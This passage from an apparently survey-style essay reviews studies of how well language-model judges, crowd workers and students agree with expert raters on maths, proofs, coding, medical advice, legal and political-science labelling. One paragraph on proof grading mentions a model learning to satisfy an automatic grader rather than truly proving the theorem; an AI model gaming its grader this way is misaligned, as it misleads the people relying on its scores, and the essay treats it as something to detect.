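Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving with judging on 350 questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. For each one they took a correct and an incorrect answer written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Answer keys and test cases settled which was which, so the standard here is objective correctness, not an expert's opinion. The judge model saw each pair twice, in both orders, and inconsistent choices counted as wrong. (A judge that made one random guess and stuck to it would score 50%, and one that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.)

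| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All questions, solving | All questions, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, which doesn't fit well with the view that checking is much easier. The comparison also favours judging, because a guess between two answers is right far more often than a guess at an open question. The models judged better than they solved in maths, but much worse in coding. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same reversal.

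Whether checking code is much easier than writing it, equally hard or harder depends on whether the rater can run the code. Checking was trivial for Tan and colleagues, who could sort right programs from wrong ones by running tests, but the judge models had to read two programs and work out what each would do.

Agreement also depends on the rater. On the same 42 coding pairs, Claude 3 Haiku scored 21% and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 100%, a difference that features of the task can't explain.

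A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers and 44.8% on pairs of its own. Some of that gap comes from how Tan and colleagues built the pairs. They kept only questions that the answering model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which are the questions where that model's uncertainty is highest.

### Difficulty, the answer's author and the judge

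Zhou and colleagues examined these influences separately. Fifteen models attempted problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and each then judged answers from all fifteen without a reference answer. The study measured a problem's difficulty as the share of attempts that failed, averaged over the models.

As problems got harder, judges rejected more correct answers, but their success at catching wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests that they rejected correct answers because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solution was sometimes wrong. On hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers. A judge that works this way doesn't benefit much from checking being easier than producing, because it produces an answer in order to check one.

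The strength of the model that wrote the answer had the opposite pattern, barely affecting how often judges accepted correct answers but greatly affecting how often they rejected wrong ones. As a judge of maths solutions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers from weak models contain contradictions and surface slips, while those from strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. This could greatly reduce chance-corrected agreement. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts all its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are right for 83% of answers, but kappa is only about 0.25.

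A judge's own solving ability predicted its accuracy well on average, and best on problems of medium difficulty, where correlations were above 0.9. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% (guessing would give 50%), and better solvers were only slightly more accurate. On hard verbal reasoning problems, solving ability didn't predict accuracy at all.

In a study of nine tasks, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) also found that better solvers tend to be more accurate verifiers. But better solvers also more readily accepted wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Verifiers helped most when they came from a different family than the solver. The study measured this help as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the same as Song and colleagues' gap when the filter simply accepts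 or rejects each answer.

By that measure, mathematical and logical tasks gained the most from verification. This is the best evidence that the kind of task matters in the way the checking view implies. The same experiments also show how unstable a measured gap is. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers, and Lu and colleagues think this is because the models had already checked their work before answering. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

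### Grading mathematical proofs

Proofs are a standard example of something much harder to find than to check. If that difference in difficulty determined agreement, automatic graders should agree with mathematicians on every kind of proof nearly as often as mathematicians agree with each other.

That ceiling is lower in mathematics than the field's reputation suggests. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several evaluators independently graded answers to 43 research-level questions on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. These experts agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. The usual grader for each question knew its subject better than these evaluators, so the real ceiling may be higher.

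In late 2025, automatic graders still looked weak. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy. If that figure counts exact matches on the four grades in the benchmark's public grading prompt, random guessing would score about 25%, so the result is poor but better than chance. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a grader that also received a reference solution and marking guidelines. The paper described this grader as a reasonable proxy for experts but still used human grades for its main results.

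The 2026 measurements cover a wider range of mathematics. Naik and colleagues had six models mark Olympiad proofs as correct or incorrect without a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) supplied a reference solution. *LemmaBench* (2026) used lemmas from new research papers, and *GTBench* (2026) used graduate-level graph theory. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US Olympiad.

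| Date | Study | Proofs | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | *LemmaBench* | Research lemmas | Experts accepted 67–83% of the proofs that the judge model accepted |
| April 2026 | Naik and colleagues | Olympiad, no reference solution | Balanced accuracy of 76.6–87.7% |
| June 2026 | *GTBench* | Graduate graph theory | Kappa of 0.48–0.64 |
| August 2026 | Grayzel | Olympiad, with reference solution | Kappa of 0.57–0.72 on pass or fail |
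| October 2026 | Ospanov and colleagues | Olympiad with planted errors, marked 0–7 | All 20 models below the 0.76 weighted kappa between experts |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The measures differ too much for the table to show a trend over time, but it does show that there is no single level of agreement for "checking proofs".

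The most informative comparison is between grading with and without a reference solution. Without one, the small models in the study by Naik and colleagues trailed the frontier models by up to about 10 points of balanced accuracy. With one, two of the three cheap models that Grayzel tested were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at predicting the human pass or fail. Grading 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus. Grayzel's explanation is that a judge with a reference has less to work out for itself. The reference lets weaker models check proofs that are still just as hard to find. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since the two studies used different models, pass marks and measures.

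Raw agreement in Grayzel's main sample ran from 80% to 88%. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% for human graders in competitions with right-or-wrong marking, but a judge that gave every proof in Grayzel's sample a failing mark would have reached 71.5%. The frontier models also kept a small lead in ranking proofs by quality. Finer grading is harder for judge models in general, and Ospanov and colleagues tested it by matching each planted error to a specific deduction in the marking scheme. Their two experts gave identical marks 58% of the time and came within one mark 85% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 48 solutions to six problems, but none of the models matched the experts' consistency.

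A judge can also miss an error that it is able to find. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty step and approved it, and sometimes filled in a missing argument and then gave the proof credit for it. With twelve specialised prompts combined, the model identified all but 3 of 140 errors, though another model had annotated the errors and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations. No single prompt did nearly as well, and the strict ones also rejected many correct proofs. A badly chosen prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Accuracy changed with the prompt even though the proofs, and the difficulty of finding them, stayed the same.

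Barkallah and colleagues changed the form of the proof instead. A model rewrites it as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks them one at a time. On competition proofs, this method found roughly 90% of faulty steps, about as many as reading the whole proof, with fewer false alarms. On 100 longer research papers with errors their authors later acknowledged, it found substantially more errors than reading the whole proof did. Rewriting can't change how hard the proof was to discover, so the improvement must come from making the proof easier to check.

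Outside competitions, the results are harder to interpret. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, describes standard judge-model methods as correlating poorly with expert judgment. In *LemmaBench*, experts reviewed only 44 proofs, all of which the judge model had accepted, and rejected between a sixth and a third of them. That rejection rate doesn't show how often experts would disagree with the judge overall. If 8 proofs in 100 are correct, and a judge accepts those 8 plus 2 flawed ones, experts would reject 20% of the proofs it accepted but agree with it on 98 of the 100.

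In *GTBench*, the judge model and human experts agreed closely on GPT-5's overall accuracy (82% versus 81%) but only moderately on single proofs, with kappas between the judge and individual experts no higher than 0.64. GPT-5 was the only model on which the two assessments converged. The judge seemed to miss subtle errors in definitions, which may have as much to do with knowledge of graph theory as with the difficulty of following a proof.

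Automatic and expert scores could also disagree on proofs that a model has revised with the grader's help, because the model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of proving the theorem. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) found that blind expert scores and automatic scores were highly consistent for its own system, and recommends treating any divergence as a possible sign of this problem.

### Which of the three has predicted agreement best

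No study has compared how well the gap between producing and checking, the absolute difficulty of checking and the judge's solving ability predict agreement across many tasks with expert labels. The available evidence most strongly supports solving ability as a predictor, followed by the difficulty of checking and then the gap.

However, solving ability is better for predicting which models will judge a given task well than which tasks a given model will judge well. On *JudgeBench*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all solved more of the coding problems than the maths problems but judged maths better, so their solving scores would have predicted the wrong order. But Lu and colleagues found that tasks on which models solve more problems tend to be easier to verify. Measuring solving ability also requires an answer key. Exam questions have one, but for proofs or essays, someone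 qualified would first have to grade the judge's own attempts.

Results from changing the check itself, such as by supplying a reference solution or dividing a proof into modules, support the view that agreement depends on the absolute difficulty of checking. There is no standard way to measure that difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used the difficulty of solving as a stand-in, and their main results held when they estimated solving difficulty without knowing the correct answers. It can therefore be used to forecast how often a judge will accept correct answers, but not how often the judge will catch wrong ones, which depended much more on which model had written them.

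The main evidence that the gap in difficulty between producing and checking itself matters is that maths and logic gained the most from verification in tests by Lu and colleagues. But those gains measure improvement after filtering, which can fall while raw agreement rises. A large gap also didn't help small models check Sudoku, and agreement on proofs still varies despite the gap.

All these experiments used models as judges. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers would struggle with questions as hard as theirs, which is plausible, but they didn't test crowd workers. Solving ability may predict judging accuracy less well for people, who can check a completed Sudoku grid without solving the puzzle first.

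## The view that agreement depends on the knowledge needed to spot errors

Abigail leases some telephones for two years from April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and another $9,000 at the end. A model asked what expense her accounts should show for 2023 might answer $3,000, the amount she paid that year. Many people would accept this answer, which contains no arithmetic mistake, but an accountant would reject it because the simplified rule for low-value leases spreads the whole $21,000 evenly over the two years. That makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months from April to December.

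On the knowledge view, cheap and expert labels differ where noticing an error takes facts or training that the cheap rater lacks. Agreement should then recover once someone supplies the missing fact, even though the task and the rater stay the same. Suppose a rater is given an invented wrong answer to a question that Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) put to language models in *No Free Labels*. A rater who knows the relevant rule can check the answer easily, whereas a long proof would be hard to check even with the right knowledge. A rater who doesn't know the rule won't find the error by rereading the answer carefully.

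### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, chose two fields in which they expected laypeople to miss inaccuracies. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, each group working in its own field, picked the better answer overall. They also compared the two answers on two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate or easier to follow. GPT-4 made the same choices as a judge model, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to act as an expert in the field. The experts and GPT-4 both gave reasons. GPT-4 agreed with the experts at these rates:

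| Question type | Dietetics | Dietetics, as an expert | Mental health | Mental health, as an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Dietitians agreed with each other on the overall choice 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Correcting for chance widens the gap between 64% and 75% agreement. If each answer won equally often, the corresponding kappas would be 0.28 and 0.50.

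Some of the experts' reasons fit the knowledge view. Dietitians objected to outdated claims about nutrients and mistakes about allergens, and one rejected an answer that blamed carbohydrates alone for a health risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone which condition they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers.

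Other disagreements had little to do with facts. GPT-4 treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could take in. One psychologist pointed out that too much information might cause needless worry in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This is also professional knowledge, but it is knowledge about clients, which a rater would not gain by looking up every claim in the answer.

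The accuracy results don't fit the view well. If missing facts caused most of the disagreement, GPT-4 should have agreed with the experts least on accuracy, but in mental health it agreed with them most there. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learned mental health from well-structured sources, while dietetics is full of fads and conflicting advice. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. The samples are also small. Each type of narrower question came up only about ten times per field, and a single changed verdict among the 25 could account for the 4 points that GPT-4 gained on the overall choice by acting as an expert.

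Ten crowd workers per field also made the overall choice, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues think this is because developers tune models on laypeople's preferences. These figures can't establish how often the crowd workers disagreed with the experts. If GPT-4 matches crowd workers on 80% of choices and dietitians on 64%, crowd workers and dietitians could agree with each other on anything from 44% to 84%.

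### Specialist labels in finance, medicine and law

If a model lacks a fact, thinking for longer shouldn't supply it. Two studies of specialist annotation roughly test this. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave language models the codebooks (the written definitions and rules for each label) for six expert-labelled datasets and counted how often the models chose the experts' label. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 200 items from each of five of these datasets and added two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

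| What annotators label | Field | GPT-4o (2024 study) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two people or organisations in a document are related | Finance | 67.2% | 73.0% |
| Whether a sentence signals looser or tighter monetary policy | Finance | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| How a treatment plan relates to the patient's main problem | Medicine | 65.8% | not tested |
| What part a passage plays in a research abstract | Medicine | 79.3% | 84.5% |
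| Type of clause in a contract | Law | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Function of a section in a court decision | Law | 44.4% | 46.5% |

Both studies treat the experts' labels as correct, so any mistakes or arbitrary choices by the experts lower the models' scores. The models are also old, and newer ones may have more knowledge.

Extra reasoning did little to improve accuracy. In 2024, having GPT-4o reason step by step, take a majority vote over five attempts, or revise its own draft raised its average accuracy by 1 to 2 points. In 2025, the same techniques lowered a model's average accuracy in six of eight cases. The two reasoning models did slightly better than the best ordinary models on most datasets, but the difference was statistically significant in only 2 of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. With 200 items per dataset, a moderate improvement could easily fail to reach statistical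 significance.

Tseng and colleagues also had three models compare their labels and reasons for up to two rounds. In the 2024 study, these discussions produced less accurate labels than the best single model. In the 2025 study, they beat a majority vote over the models' first answers, but scored lower than the models would have if they had settled on the correct label whenever one of them had given it at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether the label was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often, but often in the wrong direction. By the end, the models agreed with one another almost perfectly on all five datasets, including the court decisions, on which no single model had scored above 47.5% before the discussion.

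Missing knowledge could explain these results, but so could a vague codebook, since a model can't work out by thinking harder where the experts drew the line between two labels. The two legal tasks suggest that the clarity of the codebook matters. Lawyers helped to label both datasets, yet models matched the labels on more than 80% of contract clauses and fewer than half of the sections of court decisions. The number of labels can't explain the difference, because the contract task had 32 and the court task only seven. Perhaps the wording of many clauses makes their type obvious, while deciding whether a paragraph states a legal rule or applies it depends more on the annotators' conventions.

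Labeling text on a technical subject does not always require technical knowledge. Models did well on the COVID-19 research abstracts, probably because a reader can often tell from the wording alone that a sentence describes a method or a finding. A non-expert crowd also labeled that dataset. Someone forecasting agreement would therefore need to consider what knowledge the label requires rather than what field the text comes from.

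### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether each judge model could answer the questions itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public test. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong.

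In one version of the test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer and had to choose between them. These are the kappas with the human annotators:

| Judge model | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Couldn't answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
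| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Every judge agreed with the annotators much less on questions it couldn't answer. Those questions may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the effect of the reference is better evidence that knowledge was responsible. Giving GPT-4o a correct answer raises its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same questions and pairs of answers. The knowledge view predicts this, but many of the questions also involve calculation, so the reference saves the judge some work as well as supplying the rule.

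The reference has to be correct. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human one, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed was correct, and 0.21 with a human reference edited to be wrong. Whether the reference was right mattered much more than who wrote it. Unverified references can easily be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found 15 of them incorrect or badly reasoned.

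A reference answer can also make up for a weaker model. The small Qwen 2.5 7B, given a human reference, judged single answers as right or wrong with kappas of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. The corresponding kappas for GPT-4o without a reference were 0.46 and 0.16. An earlier paper, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), also reports that models with a reference answer could accurately grade questions they had answered wrongly.

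A judge that can't spot the errors in an answer probably rates it as if it had none. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models without reference answers and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own.

There are two reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. The financial professionals could see the reference when they graded, so some of the extra agreement may come from experts and judges following the same document. The researchers also wrote or chose questions with a single right answer and dropped the 14% of responses that the annotators couldn't agree on.

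### Poets, teachers and students

Long before language models existed, psychologists who study creativity had to decide whether non-experts could replace expert raters. In their standard method, a panel of experts rates poems, collages or inventions independently and without a rubric, but assembling the panel is expensive. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether students could replace the experts. Ten published poets and 106 students rated the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems, written by other students in ten minutes. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

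Noise can't explain a correlation this low. The reliability of the average rating was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, so the correlation could have been as high as √(0.83 × 0.94) = 0.88 by the formula for the expert ceiling. Dividing the observed 0.22 by 0.88 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.25. As a group, the students had a consistent opinion about which poems were creative, but it was only weakly related to the poets' opinion.

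Short stories gave a different result. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) compared how ten professional writers and 106 students rated 205 stories. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.72. For random groups of ten students, the correlation with the writers averaged 0.56.

The same correction explains most of the difference between 0.72 and 0.56. The reliability of the average rating was 0.93 for both the writers and the full group of 106 students, but 0.53 for ten students. The estimated true correlation is therefore nearly the same for the full crowd (0.77) and for groups of ten (0.80). Individual students were noisy judges of stories, but much of the noise cancelled out in a large group. A developer in this position can improve agreement by paying for more crowd labels. This would not have helped with the poems, because the students'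 average opinion was wrong and more ratings would only have measured it more precisely.

People with much less expertise than professional writers could still judge the stories well. Kaufman and colleagues also recruited 41 "quasi-experts" (students of creativity research, trainee teachers and working English teachers), whose average ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.89. The quasi-experts were paid a small amount, so they may also have read more carefully than the students who took part for course credit. Popov and colleagues' translation raters had also done well by working carefully, without formal training.

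Familiarity with a kind of work may matter more than credentials for agreeing with experts. In an earlier study that Kaufman and colleagues describe, gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed with experts on poems at a correlation of 0.78. For films, critics' ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of IMDb users, who could count as quasi-experts, but at 0.43 with those of college students.

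The second experiment in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* was about engineering rather than art. Experts, quasi-experts and novices rated a mousetrap design. The results for the engineering quasi-experts were mixed, and the paper concludes that some domains may require more expertise than others.

Galati (2015) proposed that whether experts and non-experts agree depends on how complex the judgment is. But it is hard to tell how complex a judgment is without looking at the ratings. A three-line poem seems simpler than a story, so someone forecasting the results might well have expected more agreement on the poems. With hindsight, it is easy to argue the opposite, that a very short poem is harder to judge because it gives an untrained reader little to go on. These studies also cannot fully separate knowledge from taste, because the raters used their own sense of what is creative.

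### Moving knowledge into the instructions

A reference answer shows the rater what a correct answer contains. A rubric lists that content item by item, often with how much each item is worth. In both cases, the expert works out the content once, and cheap raters can then check thousands of answers against it. The raters still have to recognise the content when it is worded differently.

How much knowledge a rubric gives the rater depends on how its criteria are worded. For Abigail's lease, a rater can check the criterion "gives an expense of $7,875 for 2023" by looking for that number, but has to know the simplified lease treatment to check the criterion "applies the simplified lease treatment correctly".

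*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes. Two of its authors rated answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. They argue that the answers could be rated reliably without specialist legal training. A judge model matched the human ratings on 88.3% of answers, or a kappa of about 0.74. Most mismatches arose because the judge was stricter. It rejected 10.8% of all answers when the humans accepted them, and accepted 0.9% when the humans rejected them. The comparison doesn't include lawyers' ratings, but the official answer presumably kept the raters' judgments close to a lawyer's.

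On longer professional tasks, judge models with rubrics come close to expert judgment but don't match it perfectly. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 open-ended legal tasks, and the judge model Qwen3.6-27B agreed with them on 79% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. The better judge models on *PRBench* reached a similar level. Smaller models can do worse with the same rubric, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on *PRBench*, with a kappa of 0.54. The *PRBench* experts also used the rubrics but agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.59, so written criteria still leave plenty of room for disagreement. Neither paper compares these results with those of judges without a rubric, so the agreement can't be credited to the rubric alone.

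A rater can also notice a fault and still disagree with an expert about how much it matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave the essay minimal credit, a score of 1, for this omission, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. Three judge models all noted the missing citation and still gave scores of 5.5 or 6, the tier for a correct answer with acceptable reasoning. In this single essay, the models had the knowledge to spot the error but gave it less weight than one examiner did. The examiners disagreed with each other far more than the models did.

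The shared mistakes that Han and Kim found among judge models also occur when the judges have a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On 92 criteria that one cheap automatic judge got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their errors were independent. This could be due to shared gaps in medical knowledge, ambiguous criteria, or physicians' labelling errors. The three models' combined verdict did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the paper's benchmarks.

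References can also make judgments worse when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who all work at the company Hosho, varied only what judge models saw. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, giving the judges a correct reference summary along with the original article cancelled 82% of the precision gained from showing them the article. The judges presumably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

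To check a summary, a judge needs the original article. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge model that saw only this reply approved it in all three attempts. When it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the error. On a larger set of claims, access to the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80. Without the source, the most expensive judge was less accurate than any of the three judges with the source, even though it cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

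### Rating the knowledge in advance

A developer can check before labeling starts whether raters will have the source document. If the correct verdict depends on an article, a policy or a set of medical notes that raters won't see, the developer can safely predict poor agreement with experts. That prediction has limited use, because the obvious response is to supply the document, and the developer then needs to know how well raters who have it will agree with experts.

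Knowledge that raters already have is harder to assess, and a task's field alone is a poor guide to it. On answers from *LEXam* (2025), a collection of 340 law exams, legal experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.75, and both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed Calderon and colleagues' statistical test for replacing a human annotator. On a Polish exam for members of an appeal chamber, however, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that automatic grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The exams differ in country, language and graders, so there are many possible explanations for the different results. But a developer who knew only that the task required legal training would have made the same forecast for both.

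The measure that worked best was whether the judge can answer the question itself. This usually isn't known in advance, because grading the judge's attempts takes an answer key or a qualified grader. A developer who has a trusted key could give it to the judge, so the measure is most useful for deciding which questions most urgently need a reference answer.

A developer using crowd workers can ask what a rater would have to know and whether people on the platform are likely to know it. This is harder with language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about dietetics, law and accounting, and it is hard to guess from a task description what knowledge they lack. Szymanski and colleagues could explain afterwards why GPT-4 did better on accuracy in mental health than in dietetics. But if the results had been reversed, they could have been explained just as easily by saying that nutrition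 is a matter of measurable facts and psychotherapy a matter of clinical judgment.

A fairer test would have experts rate the knowledge requirement first. Before seeing any answers, a few dietitians could read the 25 requests and mark those on which they would expect a layperson or GPT-4 to miss a serious mistake. This would take them far less time than comparing 25 pairs of answers, and it would count as a forecast because it involves no labeling of outputs. The researchers could then collect expert labels and check whether agreement was lower on the marked requests. None of the studies by Szymanski and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues, or Tseng and colleagues included this step, so their results show that missing knowledge can lower agreement but not how well anyone can predict where it will.

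## The view that agreement falls as tasks become more subjective

On the subjectivity view, cheap raters and experts agree less often the more a label depends on who gives it. Two readers will nearly always agree on whether a sentence mentions taxes, but they will often disagree on whether it is moving. Many people would call rating poems subjective and expect poor agreement for that reason alone. The students who rated poems so differently from published poets may have lacked knowledge, or they may simply have liked different poems. The view is easy to apply because anyone can tell from a task description whether it asks for an opinion. But people call tasks subjective for different reasons, which predict different patterns of agreement.

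### Taste, loose instructions and professional standards

Suppose a researcher shows people a short story about a lighthouse keeper. If she asks which of two endings they prefer, they may disagree because their tastes differ. If she asks whether the story is "emotional", they may react the same way but disagree about whether a calm description of a funeral counts as emotional, because her instructions don't say. If she asks whether the ending feels earned, experienced writers may agree because they have learned to look for the same things, while other readers' answers vary widely.

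When taste is the only source of disagreement, and tastes vary the same way among experts and crowd workers, an expert is as likely to match a crowd worker as another expert. If 70% of each group prefer the same one of two endings, any two people match with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whichever groups they come from. But the majority votes of two large groups would almost always match.

Loose instructions also lower agreement for everyone, mainly on borderline items, and better rules should raise it. Professional standards lead experts to agree with one another but not with outsiders. In that case collecting more crowd labels wouldn't help, as with the students' ratings of poems.

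| Source of disagreement | Experts with one another | Cheap raters with experts | Effect of clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Low | About as low | Small |
| Loose instructions | Low | Low, on the same items | Both rise |
| Professional standards | High | Low | Small, unless someone can write the standard down |

Most real tasks mix all of these.

### Fourteen tasks from political science

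Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They chose one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies that sort texts into categories, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, each labelled every text separately. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

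The coders' agreement with one another varied enormously, as seven of the tasks show:

| What the coders looked for | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

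Ranking these tasks by how subjective they sound roughly identifies the ones with the most and least agreement. But the coders' alpha was only half as high for the enforcement of smoking bans as for moral rhetoric, even though enforcement probably sounds less subjective.

On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average fell to 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. So the models agreed less with the coders when the coders agreed less with one another, and they did about as well as another coder would have. Taste or loose instructions explain this pattern much better than professional standards, which would have left the models well below the coders.

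The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were almost the same, at 0.085 and 0.239.

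Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. The researchers recruited 165 workers, about 11 per codebook, and gave each one 20 texts from one task, half from those the models had disagreed on most and half from those they had disagreed on least. On these texts, the crowd's average alpha with the coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models matched the coders better on 11 of the 14 tasks. The workers also disagreed more among themselves on the texts that divided the coders and the models. Once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, the workers' political knowledge, education and news reading didn't reliably predict how well they matched the coders.

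Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the models' agreement with the coders follows the coders' agreement with each other from task to task, whereas the crowd's doesn't. In their results for individual tasks, the crowd's average alpha with the coders was 0.21 on the more reliable tasks and 0.19 on the others. But the models' average on the same 20 texts per task fell only from 0.36 to 0.30. Across the 14 tasks, the coders' own alpha correlates at about 0.41 with both the models' and the crowd's, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. The models clearly agree with the coders more than the crowd does, but it is harder to tell from these samples whether the two also respond differently to less reliable tasks.

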